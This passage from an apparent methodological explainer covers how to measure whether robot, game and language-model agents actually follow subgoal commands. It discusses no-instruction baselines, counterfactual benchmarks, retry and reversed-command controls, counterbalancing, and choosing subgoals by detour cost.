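| π0 | Removed at test | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Lian and colleagues' model | Given | 97.8 | 98.8 | 92.0 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
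| Lian and colleagues' model | Absent from training | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 | 71.4 |

OpenVLA-OFT scores 97.1 per cent with instructions and 69.1 per cent without them, so the first score alone overstates how well it follows instructions. Its excess compliance, the difference between the two scores, is 28 percentage points, compared with 45 for π0.5.

The Goal suite gives different results because its ten tasks share one scene. In the other three suites, each scene goes with a single task, so a policy can infer the task from the scene alone. A policy that always did the same Goal task would score 10 per cent, and three of the four scores without language are within 0.2 percentage points of that.

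Lian and colleagues explain the pattern with an inequality from information theory:

I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side measures how much the agent's actions, a, reveal about the instruction, ℓ, to someone who already knows the scene, v. The right side measures how uncertain that person was about the instruction before seeing the actions. If every scene comes with only one instruction, the right side is zero, so the left side must be zero too, even for a perfectly obedient agent. Such scenes are equivalent to subgoal A. With ten equally likely instructions in a scene, the limit rises to log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

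π0 is the odd one out. Without an instruction it scored 26.8 per cent on the Object suite, where Lian and colleagues' language-free model managed 99.6. The scenes clearly contain enough information to identify the task. Either π0 had learned to rely on language even where it didn't need to, or the missing instruction disrupted it.

### When the instruction conflicts with the default

Fang and colleagues built LIBERO-CF to see which tasks the models carry out when the instruction and the scene point to different tasks. It keeps LIBERO's scene layouts but assigns new, feasible tasks that the models rarely or never saw while training on those scenes. Its 50 tasks are divided into four suites. CF-Spatial has 15 tasks that target objects from the original background, CF-Object has 10 that target different objects, CF-Long has 10 longer tasks with new targets, and CF-OOD has 15 with objects absent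 from this training. The models attempted each task 50 times.

Fang and colleagues score *grounding* (the gripper touched the target object) separately from *success* (the robot finished the task). Each has a "faithful" score, which counts runs that follow the new instruction, and a "biased" score, which counts runs that follow the original training task instead. These are the averages, in per cent.

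| Model | Faithful grounding | Faithful success | Biased grounding | Biased success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 0.4 | 83.6 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 9.6 | 63.0 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 13.2 | 65.6 | 60.9 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 | 13.8 | 56.1 | 39.3 |

Every model completed the old task far more often than the one in its instruction, with rates for the old task ranging from 39 to 79 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Low faithful scores alone could mean that the robots lacked the skill for the new tasks, but the biased scores show that they were not just moving at random.

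A single run can count towards both grounding scores. On CF-Spatial, π0 touched the instructed object in 70.9 per cent of runs and the original one in 37.1 per cent. These add up to 108 per cent, so it touched both objects in at least 8 per cent of runs. Scoring only the instructed object would count those runs as full successes.

The biased scores also help to check whether an empty instruction reveals a model's real default. With no instruction, OpenVLA-OFT completed the original task 98.2 per cent of the time on the Object suite. On CF-Object, where the instruction named a different object, it still completed the original task 97.6 per cent of the time. Naming a different object made almost no difference, so the empty instruction seems to reveal this model's default accurately.

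For π0 the same check fails. It completed 15.6 per cent of the Long tasks without an instruction, but on CF-Long it completed the original task 63.1 per cent of the time when instructed to do something else. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of runs may not cover the same scenes equally and a new long instruction can share wording with the old one. Still, if the empty instruction showed π0's default behaviour, it would be strange for that behaviour to appear four times as often under a conflicting command. More likely, π0 needs an ordinary sentence in its input to function normally, and a baseline without one underestimates p0.

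Fang and colleagues also made heatmaps of where π0.5 grasped over 50 trials of pick-and-place tasks in CF-Spatial. With the training instruction, the grasps clustered tightly around the training object. With a new instruction, they spread over both the new object and the training object. With an empty instruction, they still centred mainly on the training object. Such a heatmap is the robot equivalent of the visit map in step 5, and it shows in advance which objects would make poor subgoals.

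They then removed the training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and gave the same new instructions. Across OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5, average grounding rose from 39.0 to 64.4 per cent and average success from 20.0 to 40.0 per cent. OpenVLA-OFT's grounding rose from 6.8 to 31.9 per cent. So the models had some ability to do the new tasks, and the training object had been drawing them away from those tasks.

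The rise alone doesn't measure obedience, though, because the arm might reach for whatever is left once its usual target is gone. That would raise p0 for the remaining objects along with p1. Running the scenes with the target removed and no instruction would separate the two effects.

Tests on a real robot arm include a clear case of the confound. Fang and colleagues gave π0.5 twenty demonstrations of putting an apple and then a banana on a tray. When they told it to put only the apple on the tray, it often went on to add the banana. An experimenter who treated the apple's placement as the subgoal and stopped watching at that point would have recorded a success that the default path fully explains.

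Another scene had three identical cups, and most of the training demonstrations used the middle one. The robot went for the middle cup in 8 of 10 runs when the instruction named the left cup, and in 7 of 10 when it named the right. Ten runs per instruction is enough to detect an effect that large. But if the robot never touched an object in ten baseline runs, p0 for that object could still be as high as 26 per cent.

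### Amplifying the difference a command makes

A baseline can also be part of the agent. Fang and colleagues propose *counterfactual action guidance*, which computes two actions from the same camera image, one with the instruction (a₁) and one without (a₀), and exaggerates the difference:

a = a₀ + ω(a₁ − a₀)

With ω = 0 the robot follows its default, and with ω = 1 it acts as it normally would. Suppose the default is to move the gripper 4 centimetres to the left, and the instruction reduces that to 2. The instruction has shifted the action 2 centimetres to the right, but the gripper still moves left. With ω = 1.5 it moves 1 centimetre left, and with ω = 3 it moves 2 centimetres right. Fang and colleagues used ω = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT and 1.5 for the other models. Larger values made the arm clumsier.

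Fang and colleagues estimated a₀, the action the robot would take from vision alone, in two ways. They ran the same model without the instruction, and they trained a second model without language. For π0.5, the first method raised faithful success from 13.2 to 16.8 per cent, and the second raised it to 21.7 per cent. Biased success fell from 60.9 per cent to 43.5 with the first method and 36.2 with the second. They conclude that the separately trained model gives the more reliable estimate. That fits the worry about artefacts, but the evidence is mixed, because dropping the instruction worked better for X-VLA, with a faithful success rate of 19.5 per cent against 17.1 for the separately trained model.

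Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 with the instruction hidden at random, so that the model would get used to acting without it. This taught the model to ignore instructions, and faithful grounding on CF-Spatial fell from 39.3 to 9.5 per cent, even with guidance. An experimenter who did this to get a cleaner baseline would have damaged the instruction-following that the test is meant to measure.

SIMA applies almost the same formula to the scores its policy gives to possible actions. Guidance noticeably improved its performance in three research environments. In a subgoal test, any oddity in how the agent handles a missing command can also affect its commanded runs, because at every step the formula uses the action the agent would take without a command.

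### Nonsense instructions and remembered places

Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction "Pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket" with filler such as "fdsgfdsgsd" or "xxx" rather than an empty input. The robot made nearly the same movements and went for the salad dressing. When they kept the original instruction but replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper still reached for the spot where it usually stood.

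Zhou and colleagues report these as observations of individual runs, without rates, so they show that such behaviour happens but not how common it is. Their measurements with displaced objects are consistent with this behaviour. The success rates of OpenVLA and π0 fell to zero once an object had moved more than 0.2 units from its usual position, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. A default path can evidently lead to a remembered place, regardless of what is there now. If the subgoal is an object, the baseline should therefore include some runs with the object moved or absent, to show whether the agent visits the object or its usual location by default.

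### Policies that never had commands

A policy trained without commands shows how much of a test any agent could pass without instructions, which makes it a good check on the test itself. Removing an agent's command measures something slightly different.

Lian and colleagues trained such a policy on demonstrations of a humanoid robot working at a table, and evaluated it on 24 tasks from another benchmark, RoboCasa. It succeeded 44.6 per cent of the time without instructions, while the same kind of model with instructions succeeded 47.8 per cent of the time. A developer who saw only the second figure could spend months trying to improve the robot's understanding of language, even though almost nothing in the benchmark requires it.

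Lian and colleagues got a very different result when they trained on two large and varied collections of robot data and tested in SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks unlike the training scenes. The policy without language succeeded almost 0 per cent of the time, against 55.2 per cent for a model of the same architecture with language. They interpret this as a visual shortcut that fails in unfamiliar surroundings. In training, the language-free policy's error in predicting actions had been 0.13, which they call comparable to the full model's 0.08, though it is more than 50 per cent higher. A default reach rate measured in one set of scenes therefore can't serve as the baseline for another.

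SIMA's developers used the same control in video games, training a version of the agent without language input and running it on the same tasks. On a set of tasks in the space-exploration game *No Man's Sky*, this version succeeded 11 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for SIMA and 60 per cent for experienced human players. The large gap is good evidence that SIMA uses its instructions, although an agent without instructions can still achieve about a third of its score.

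The scoring rules probably helped to keep the 11 per cent down, because human judges failed any run in which the agent did irrelevant things first, even if it completed the task afterwards. The figure is also an average over tasks that ranged from "walk forward" to using a scanning visor to identify new animals, and an agent without instructions probably did not do equally well on both.

*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* illustrates the problem with a kitchen example. If a scene contains a knife, a cutting board and a carrot, an agent can guess that it should cut the carrot. The paper suggests using scenes that allow many different actions and, ideally, testing several instructions from the same starting state.

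Newer agents may do nothing to record when the instruction is removed. The training data for SIMA 2 include periods of inactivity, to teach the agent to stay still after finishing a task. An agent trained this way might well stand still when it has no instruction. Its p0 would then be close to zero for every distant subgoal, which wouldn't show where the agent goes during a task, so its baseline has to include the terminal goal.

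### Why a planner can't supply the default

Baseline runs are needed even in a grid with known walls, because real agents have habits that the computed shortest route doesn't show. That route is only the default path of an ideal agent. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, found a clear example with GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI. They gave it a text picture of the whole grid and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time.

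In one version, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it did so in all 100 runs. With the door removed, the key had no purpose, but the model still picked it up in 17 of 100 runs. The key also affected runs in which the model never reached it. Only about 3 per cent of moves were wasteful, but 75 per cent of those went towards the key.

A planner that optimizes only for reaching the goal never detours to collect a useless key. Suppose an experimenter placed the key off every shortest route, assumed from the planner's behaviour that p0 was zero, and then told the model to collect the key. If the model ignored the command and behaved as before, it would still pick up the key about 17 per cent of the time, and the experimenter would wrongly report this as weak compliance.

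Another grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. A planner that broke the tie at random would take the route with the key half the time. The model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. With about 100 runs, the standard error is around 5 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The key may not be the reason either, because the model might have tended to take that side of the grid anyway.

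Arghal and colleagues ran a matching grid without the key, which is the right control. But they don't report how many of those runs crossed the square where the key would have been, which is the figure needed. They do report that the model reached the goal in 71.4 per cent of runs with the key and 75.5 per cent without it, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

Planners also do worse as the environment gets harder. In the ordinary grids, the share of the model's moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97.3 per cent at 7 by 7 squares to 78.7 per cent at 15 by 15. If mistakes were independent, a model at the lower rate would complete a 20-step route without a wasted move less than 1 per cent of the time.

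An experimenter also can't safely read the default off the model's own probabilities, such as how likely a language model is to choose "up" as its next word. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing before it answers, and Arghal and colleagues found that by the end of this reasoning the probability of the chosen action is close to 1. The uncertainty is in which reasoning the model writes, so they estimated its policy by running it repeatedly and counting the actions it chose. For a small network that doesn't reason in writing, an experimenter can map the probabilities at every square of a maze directly.

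### Language-model agents with tools

Many language-model agents work with files, web browsers and databases. Suppose an agent's terminal objective is to fix a failing test in a software project, and its subgoal is to update the changelog, a file that lists recent changes. Some agents update the changelog without being asked, so this subgoal needs a baseline just as much as the subgoal of reaching a square in a grid does.

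The starting state consists of the text given to the model, including the conversation so far and the results of earlier tool calls, and the machine it works on. An experimenter can save the machine as a snapshot, a complete copy of its files and settings, and restore a fresh copy for every run. Otherwise, a changelog entry written in the first run will remain in the second. Snapshots can't cover anything outside the machine, so if the agent uses live websites or sends messages, the experimenter needs recorded or simulated replies to keep conditions the same between runs.

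The experimenter can also start partway through a task by letting the agent work up to some point, saving the text and the state of the machine, and generating many continuations from there, some with the subgoal command and some without. This saves money and removes differences that arose before the command. However, the resulting p0 applies only to that starting point. Continuations from a point where the agent has just opened the changelog would give a very high p0, while continuations from an earlier point might give a low one. Three hundred continuations from three starting points are also much weaker evidence about the agent in general than 300 separate runs, so the 3/n rule holds for each starting point but not for the pooled total.

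Repeating a run exactly is often impossible. The output can vary even if the experimenter turns off random sampling so that the model always picks its most probable next word. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding errors, which occasionally make a different word the most probable, and the texts diverge from that point.

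A difference between one baseline run and one commanded run then doesn't prove that the command had an effect, even if the runs share a seed. Providers may also update a model without changing its name. Alternating baseline and commanded runs, rather than finishing one set before starting the other, at least exposes both to the same changes.

Language models pose a particular problem because they may treat the missing command as information. Given an empty message, a model might reply by asking what the user wants, or infer that something has gone wrong or that someone is testing it. A system prompt that mentions "the extra step below" with nothing after it could have a similar effect. The baseline would then record how the model handles a strange request rather than what it does by default.

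The changelog example avoids most of this, because the experimenter can delete the sentence about the changelog and leave an ordinary request to fix a test. The remaining text should make sense on its own, without a stray "then" or "also". It is worth reading the baseline transcripts for remarks about missing instructions and reporting how often they occur, although a model could be affected without remarking on it. If the deletion leaves no natural wording, the experimenter can substitute another everyday request, but this gives the agent something else to do, so the comparison is then between two commands.

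## Reversed, swapped and repeated runs as comparisons

Excess compliance can be positive even when the content of a command has no effect, as with the agent that wandered the grid after any command. Timing is also a problem, because people often give a command in response to an agent's failed first attempt, and a second attempt might have succeeded without the command.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, measured how much unhelpful text disturbs robot policies. On LIBERO's Spatial tasks, the policy GR00T N1.7 succeeded 97.7 per cent of the time with its normal instructions. Swapping the object names for random nouns lowered success only to 96.6 per cent, but an unrelated sentence lowered it to 53.2 per cent. The policy could still work out the task from the scene without the right nouns, but the unfamiliar sentence disrupted it.

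A *contrast command* is a reversed, swapped or irrelevant command that an experimenter uses as a comparison, instead of giving no command. Given results like these, it should resemble the real command as closely as possible. The table lists two kinds of contrast command and a plain retry.

| Comparison | What the experimenter does | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | Runs the agent again with a new seed and no subgoal command | Another attempt would have succeeded anyway |
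| Reversed command | Keeps the form of the command but reverses its content | Any sentence of that form would have had the same effect |
| Command for another subgoal | Sends the agent somewhere else from the same starting state | The agent goes to this subgoal whichever one it hears about |

Reversing the command would identify the wandering agent, because it would reach subgoal B as often when told to go down three rows as when told to go up three.

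### When a second attempt would have worked

Rerunning without a command matters most as a comparison when the experimenter selects runs by their outcome. Suppose an agent ignores commands and reaches its subgoal by luck in 40 per cent of runs, so that 60 out of 100 fail. If the experimenter reruns those 60 with a command, about 24 will succeed, and the command will seem to be the cause because all 60 had failed before. But about 24 would also succeed if they were rerun with new seeds and no command.

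The default reach rate for all runs isn't a good substitute for the retry. If some starting states are harder than others, the failed cases will include a larger share of the hard ones, so the overall rate will be too high for the failed cases.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, shows that a test of feedback can mislead if it doesn't include fresh retries for comparison. Small language models wrote code and got up to eight more attempts after a program failed. The smallest model solved 56.6 per cent of problems on its first try. After retries, it had solved 74.9 per cent when it started again from the original prompt, and 68.8 per cent when it saw its failed program and the test results. Without the fresh retries for comparison, the second result would look like a gain of 12.2 percentage points from feedback.

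Verma also tried a placebo, showing the model its failed program with only a notice that it was wrong. The score was again 68.8 per cent, so the test results had added nothing measurable. Models that saw their old program tended to copy it, and the gap between feedback and a fresh start nearly closed for the largest model tested. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) reports a similar problem with models that write software tests. Compared with plain resampling, real feedback lowered one model's score by 6.1 points and raised another's by 2.7, but compared with placebo feedback it made no detectable difference to either. Extra text can apparently raise or lower scores regardless of its content.

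The choice of comparison can change the conclusion. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested 290 combinations of model and coding problem in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Fresh attempts solved 26 of them. Showing the model its failed program along with facts from running it also solved 26, while showing the program with generic advice in the same layout solved 11. The facts seem to help when compared with generic advice, but not when compared with a fresh attempt. Both comparisons are correct, because the facts only made up for the harm of showing the old program. İşcan warns that the advantage over generic advice reversed in a small separate sample.

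Feedback can help more than a retry when it contains information the model couldn't have worked out alone. In *Seq@K* (2026), critiques written with access to the grading rubric fixed many more of the unmet requirements than independent retries did, while critiques written without it fixed about as many as retries.

### Corrections for failed robot runs

In *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) combined retries and reversed commands to test whether robots follow instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp, as distinct from instructions that name the task. They ran five published vision-language-action models on four simulated tasks with a WidowX robot arm, using 24 starting layouts per task and three seeds.

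For each failed run, a separate AI model watched the video and wrote a correction of one or two sentences. It then wrote an inverted version that kept the object and destination but reversed everything else it could. For example, a correction to move right and line up with a spoon's handle before closing the gripper would become an instruction to move left and line up with the bowl after opening the gripper. Park and colleagues checked 50 corrections by hand. They judged that 44 identified the cause of the failure and that the robot could have carried out all 50.

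They reran each failed case from its initial state in three ways. The retry used a new seed and no correction, while the correction and the inverted correction kept the original seed. The table gives the percentage of failed cases that succeeded in each type of rerun.

| Policy | Failed runs | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 133 | 36.1 | 17.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVLA-M1 | 115 | 26.1 | 13.0 | 18.3 |
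| QwenGR00T | 142 | 22.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| These three pooled | 390 | 28.2 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| InstructVLA | 210 | 11.9 | 7.1 | 4.3 |
| LangForce | 84 | 9.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |

A robot that used the corrections well would succeed most often with a correction, less often with a retry and least often with an inverted correction. The three general policies did best with a retry. Out of 390 failures, 110 succeeded on a retry, 50 with a correction and 46 with an inverted correction. The difference of four runs between opposite instructions suggests that it hardly mattered which one the robot received. Both succeeded less than half as often as a retry with no added instruction, so adding the sentence reduced the chance of success. Park and colleagues conclude that such instructions act as noise. Without the retries and inverted corrections, an experimenter would have seen 50 failed runs succeed after a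 correction, and might well have reported that corrections work.

"Noise" may be slightly too strong a word for the last two policies, which their developers designed to follow instructions better. Together, they succeeded in 20 runs with corrections and 10 with inverted corrections. The difference isn't statistically significant for either policy, but the content of the corrections could still have a small effect. Park and colleagues also note that a robot could follow a correction and still fail the task.

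The retry used a new seed and the corrections did not, which could have given the retry an unfair advantage. Park and colleagues therefore reran the corrections and the inverted corrections with the retry's seed. Across all five policies, the corrections rescued 10.8 per cent of failures, the inverted corrections 10.5 per cent and the retry 20.9 per cent, so the seed doesn't explain the gap.

Park and colleagues also tried a neutral sentence that asked the robot to follow the task instruction and succeed. This rescued 19.7 per cent, nearly as many as the retry, so most of the harm to these policies came from being told how to move rather than from the extra sentence itself. In versions retrained on ordinary instructions, however, the neutral sentence rescued 6.3 per cent and corrections 5.9 per cent, compared with 13.1 per cent for retries. Almost any added sentence seems to have disturbed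 these retrained policies.

Advice during the run didn't help either. When a second model monitored the robot and intervened only when it detected a failure, the general policies' success rate fell from 69.4 to 68.2 per cent. When the second model gave an instruction at every check, the rate fell to 56.5 per cent.

### Whether the arm moved the way it was told

Park and colleagues suspected the training data. Robot datasets usually attach one instruction to a whole episode, so a policy can treat the instruction as a label for the task and rely on the camera for everything else. To test this, they had a language model write 272,662 sentences, one for each segment of motion in the training episodes, and retrained all five policies with them. They gave control versions the same kind of training with only the original instructions.

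They then checked whether the robot's movements followed the corrections, regardless of task success. For each failed run, they compared the gripper's path under the correction with its path under the inverted correction, averaging the difference in position over the time both runs covered. The run passes if the path under the correction lies further in the stated direction. For example, if the correction is "right" and the gripper averages 2 centimetres further right than under the inverted correction, the run passes. An arm that ignored both instructions would pass about half the time.

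The retrained policies passed in 84.4 per cent of cases (95 per cent interval 81.8 to 86.9), the controls in 52.7 per cent (49.2 to 56.1), and the published policies in 53.5 per cent. The median shift in the stated direction was 1.74 centimetres for the retrained policies and 0.15 centimetres for the controls. The controls still responded to the stated direction to some extent, getting left and right correct in 62.3 per cent of cases but up and down in only 50.8 per cent.

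This test doesn't require the experimenter to know the default path, but it can pass when the arm follows only one of the two corrections. Suppose the arm responds to "left" but not to "right". Its path under "right" will still lie further right than its path under "left", so the run passes. To find out which command moved the arm, an experimenter could compare both paths with the original failed run, which had the same seed and no correction.

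The improvement barely showed in the success rates. The retrained policies recovered from 12.1 per cent of failures with corrections, 14.4 per cent with retries and 9.6 per cent with inverted corrections. Scoring only success would have missed a large change in how the robots responded to language. Park and colleagues suggest that success was a poor measure because robots can often solve these tasks without the instruction, and often recover from failure by trying again.

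### Tasks that depend on the instruction

To get around this, Park and colleagues built SIMPLER-IN, a benchmark in which the scene doesn't show everything the robot needs to know. In Grasp, the instruction specifies which end of a carrot to hold, and in Place, which half of a towel to put a spoon on. In Path, the robot must put a carrot on a plate, but an invisible barrier blocks one side of the carrot, and the instruction specifies which side is open. A scripted controller completed all three tasks, which shows that they are possible.

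Each policy had 24 runs per task, 12 with each version of the instruction. Each cell below gives the percentage of runs that completed the basic task, then the percentage of those successes that also followed the instruction.

| Policies, five in each group | Path | Grasp | Place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 14.2 / 0 | 55.0 / 54.5 | 50.8 / 52.5 |
| Controls | 8.3 / 0 | 50.0 / 46.7 | 23.3 / 46.4 |
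| Retrained on segments | 20.8 / 0 | 42.5 / 35.3 | 37.5 / 44.4 |

A robot that always grasps the green end of the carrot will be right half the time, and no group did clearly better than that on Grasp or Place. On Path, the retrained policies succeeded more than twice as often as the controls, but none of their successful runs followed the instructed route. The gripper passed over the barrier in all 52 successful runs across the three groups.

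The Path score is zero rather than 50 per cent because of the barrier's layout. The barrier has a second panel between the carrot and the plate, so a robot that carries the carrot straight across breaks the rule whichever side is open. It can still finish the task, because the panels are only 6 centimetres tall and it can go over them. The default route therefore fails on Path in every run, while a default habit can still score 50 per cent on Grasp and Place.

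The cameras gave no sign of the barrier, and Park and colleagues say that Path tests instruction-following rather than realistic handling of obstacles. The robots also may not have understood the instructions, rather than understanding and disregarding them, because some of the wording was rare in the new training sentences. About 84 per cent of those sentences mentioned a direction of motion, but only 0.19 per cent mentioned a side to approach from, and only 0.004 per cent, or roughly 11 sentences, identified part of an object by its colour.

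All the results come from one robot arm in one simulator, with policies trained on one dataset and tested on short tasks. The new sentences used in retraining both arrived at particular moments and described movement, and Park and colleagues didn't test which of these changes made the arm more responsive.

### Using each subgoal as the other's baseline

Grasp and Place are examples of *counterbalancing*, in which an experimenter commands two subgoals equally often and uses the runs for each as the baseline for the other. Let r(A | b) be the share of runs that reach A when the command is to visit B, and define the other three rates in the same way. The counterbalanced score is

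½ × { [r(A | a) − r(A | b)] + [r(B | b) − r(B | a)] }

Like goal sensitivity, this measure is zero for an agent that ignores its commands, however strongly it prefers A. Every run includes a command of the same form, so any disturbance that all such commands cause also cancels out.

The idea extends to more than two subgoals. In *InstructMove*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) built scenes where a robot can pick up several objects but only one fits the instruction. Each scene has one, two or five wrong objects, depending on the task. If each object is the target equally often, a policy that always picks the same one will be right in a half, a third or a sixth of the runs. They also score reaching the object separately from lifting it, so that a clumsy grasp doesn't count as choosing the wrong object.

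Counterbalancing works badly when the default path strongly favours one subgoal. In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues told four policies to pick up a different object from the one they had learned to pick up in that scene. The policies went for the old object in 86.5 to 98.3 per cent of runs and the new one in 0.5 to 13 per cent. GR00T N1.7 completed 98.5 per cent of its original tasks when told to do them. When told to pick up something else, it completed the new task 0.5 per cent of the time and the original one 90.9 per cent.

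GR00T behaved very consistently, but averaging its success over the two commands gives 49.5 per cent, which could also come from a robot choosing at random. If it never completed the new task when told to do the original one, its counterbalanced score is about 4 percentage points. Reporting each subgoal separately avoids this confusion. So does counting how often the robot performs the trained task instead of the commanded one, which Fang and colleagues did in LIBERO-CF.

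Even a correct score of 4 points is hard to interpret, because the effect of a command depends on how strong the default is. Suppose a command triples the odds that an agent goes to the subgoal it names. If the agent normally splits its visits evenly between A and B, it will visit A in 75 per cent of runs when told to visit A and in 25 per cent when told to visit B, a difference of 50 points. If it normally visits A 99 times in 100, the same commands give 99.7 and 97.1 per cent, a difference of under 3 points.

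So a small difference may mean that commands barely affect the agent's internal processing, or that they do affect it but the agent follows its default path anyway. Jiang and colleagues found signs of the second. Naming a new target changed the actions that the policies' intermediate layers predicted, and a simple classifier could identify the new target from the policies' internal activity, even though the arm usually went to the old one.

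The remedy is to record baseline runs first, then choose two subgoals that the agent visits about equally often by default. In the grid, (5,8) could be paired with (5,2), its mirror image on the other side of row 5. Pairing it with (5,5) would waste half the commands, because the agent always crosses (5,5) and reaching it would not show that the agent followed the command.

### Training on more than one command per scene

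The same pairing of scenes and commands can weaken a default during training. In *CAST*, Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025) take recorded robot trajectories and use a vision-language model to suggest other instructions the robot could have followed from the same point. A simpler policy that follows commands such as "turn left" then generates the matching movements. Human judges rated about 70 per cent of the new instructions as accurate.

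Despite the errors, adding this data improved instruction-following in navigation by 27 per cent. On Glossop and colleagues' robot arm, the new policy succeeded about twice as often as the standard one when other objects were present, but the two performed about the same when there was only one plausible thing to do. In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on full demonstrations of different commands in the same scenes, and its success rate in scenes it had not seen in training rose from 11 to 48 per cent.

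## Placing the subgoal away from the default path

An experimenter can use a map of default reach rates to rule out subgoals that the agent would often reach anyway, but this may still leave dozens of squares that it rarely visits by default. Placing the subgoal on different squares tests different things, depending on how far the square is from the agent's usual route and how much visiting it lengthens the journey.

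The *detour cost* of a subgoal g is the number of extra steps that a visit requires:

detour cost = d(start, g) + d(g, goal) − d(start, goal)

Here d is the length of the shortest route between two places, and "goal" means the terminal goal. The *separation* of g is the number of steps from g to the nearest point on the recorded default path.

In the 11 by 11 grid, the agent starts at (0,5) and its default path runs along row 5 to (10,5). Subgoal A, at (5,5), is 0 steps from this path, and visiting it adds 5 + 5 − 10 = 0 steps. Subgoal B, at (5,8), is 3 steps from the path, and visiting it adds 8 + 8 − 10 = 6 steps. In this layout, the number of added steps is always twice the distance from the path, because the agent has to leave row 5 and come back, so measuring one of them would seem to be enough.

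Placing a subgoal far from the default path doesn't guarantee that visiting it makes the journey longer. Suppose the agent starts at (0,0), its terminal goal is at (10,10), and its default path alternates one step right and one step up. The corner (0,10) is ten steps from the nearest point on that path. But it is also ten steps from the start and ten from the goal, so visiting it adds 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 steps.

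In an open grid, a subgoal close to the default path can't require a long detour if that path is a shortest route. The agent can follow the path to the point nearest the subgoal, walk to the subgoal and walk back, so the detour adds at most twice the subgoal's distance from the path. This assumes that the agent can retrace its steps. A square at the foot of a ledge might be one step from the default path but twenty steps from a way back up.

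### What the four combinations test

| | No detour cost | Positive detour cost |
|---|---|---|
| On the default path | Square A. The agent arrives with or without the command. | A useless key that the agent fetches out of habit. It again arrives without the command. |
| Off the default path | The corner (0,10). A visit shows that the command changed the route. | Square B. A visit also shows that the agent gave up progress towards its terminal goal. |

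A positive detour cost guarantees only that an agent that always takes a shortest route will not reach the subgoal. It does not guarantee a low default reach rate, as the useless key in Arghal and colleagues' grid showed.

An experimenter can use the corner, but not B, to distinguish an agent that ignores all commands from one that obeys only when obeying doesn't lengthen its route. The second agent will go to the corner when told to, while the first will continue up its staircase. The experimenter needs both kinds of subgoal to identify the second agent, because it reaches the corner on command but not B.

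A subgoal that requires no detour lies on at least one shortest route, so an agent that ignores subgoals may visit it anyway. How often this happens depends on how the agent chooses between equally short routes. An agent that goes all the way up and then all the way right passes through (0,10) every time. One that tosses a fair coin between up and right at each step gets there in one run out of 1,024. One that picks evenly among all 184,756 shortest routes gets there in one run out of 184,756. The geometry is the same in all three cases, so only baseline runs can show how a particular agent chooses.

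The number of extra steps is also an imperfect measure of what the agent gives up. Many training methods discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. Six extra steps reduce the value of the terminal reward by about 6 per cent when γ is 0.99, and by 47 per cent when γ is 0.9. If training had neither a discount nor a penalty per step, the detour to B does not reduce the agent's reward, as long as the agent arrives before the time limit. An experimenter who wants to claim that an agent gave something up should report the discount and the time limit along with the number of extra steps.

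### How soon obedience would show

In the row 5 layout, subgoals at (0,8), (5,8) and (10,8) all have a detour cost of 6 and a separation of 3. But an agent that follows the subgoal has to go up on its first move if sent to (0,8), whereas it can walk five steps along row 5 before turning if sent to (5,8). If the run ends when the agent touches its terminal goal, an agent sent to (10,8) can take nine steps that are identical to those of an agent that ignores the subgoal.

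This number is called *worst-case distinctiveness* in research on *goal recognition*, which tries to infer where an agent is heading from what it has done so far. Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) defined it in *Goal Recognition Design*, where they studied how to lay out an environment so that agents reveal their goals early. It is the length of the longest series of opening moves shared by shortest routes to two different goals. In their example, a passenger enters an airport hall and walks to either the domestic or the international gates. The passenger can take four steps straight ahead before having to turn left or right, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. A single barrier can reduce it to 0 without lengthening the shortest route to either set of gates.

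For a subgoal test, the two goals are "reach (10,5)" and "reach (10,5) after visiting the subgoal". The worst-case distinctiveness is 0 for a subgoal at (0,8), 5 for (5,8) and 9 for (10,8). For subgoal A it is 10, the length of the whole journey, because the only shortest route to the terminal goal is also the only shortest route through A. An efficient agent's moves therefore can't show that it followed the subgoal.

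A low value is useful when runs are short or likely to fail. If an agent gets stuck after four steps, its path will already show whether it was heading for (0,8), but may not show whether it was heading for (5,8). Low values also let the experimenter use more of the agent's behaviour when scoring incomplete detours. High values are useful for testing whether an agent still acts on a command several steps after receiving it.

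Barriers also work in the grid. Suppose a wall runs along the upper edge of row 5 from column 1 to column 5. The direct route still takes ten steps and the route through B still takes sixteen, but the agent can now reach B in eight steps only by going up at the start, so the worst-case distinctiveness falls from 5 to 0. But a wall may change the agent's habits, so the experimenter has to record the baseline runs again. Moving the subgoal to (0,8) has the same effect and doesn't require new baseline runs.

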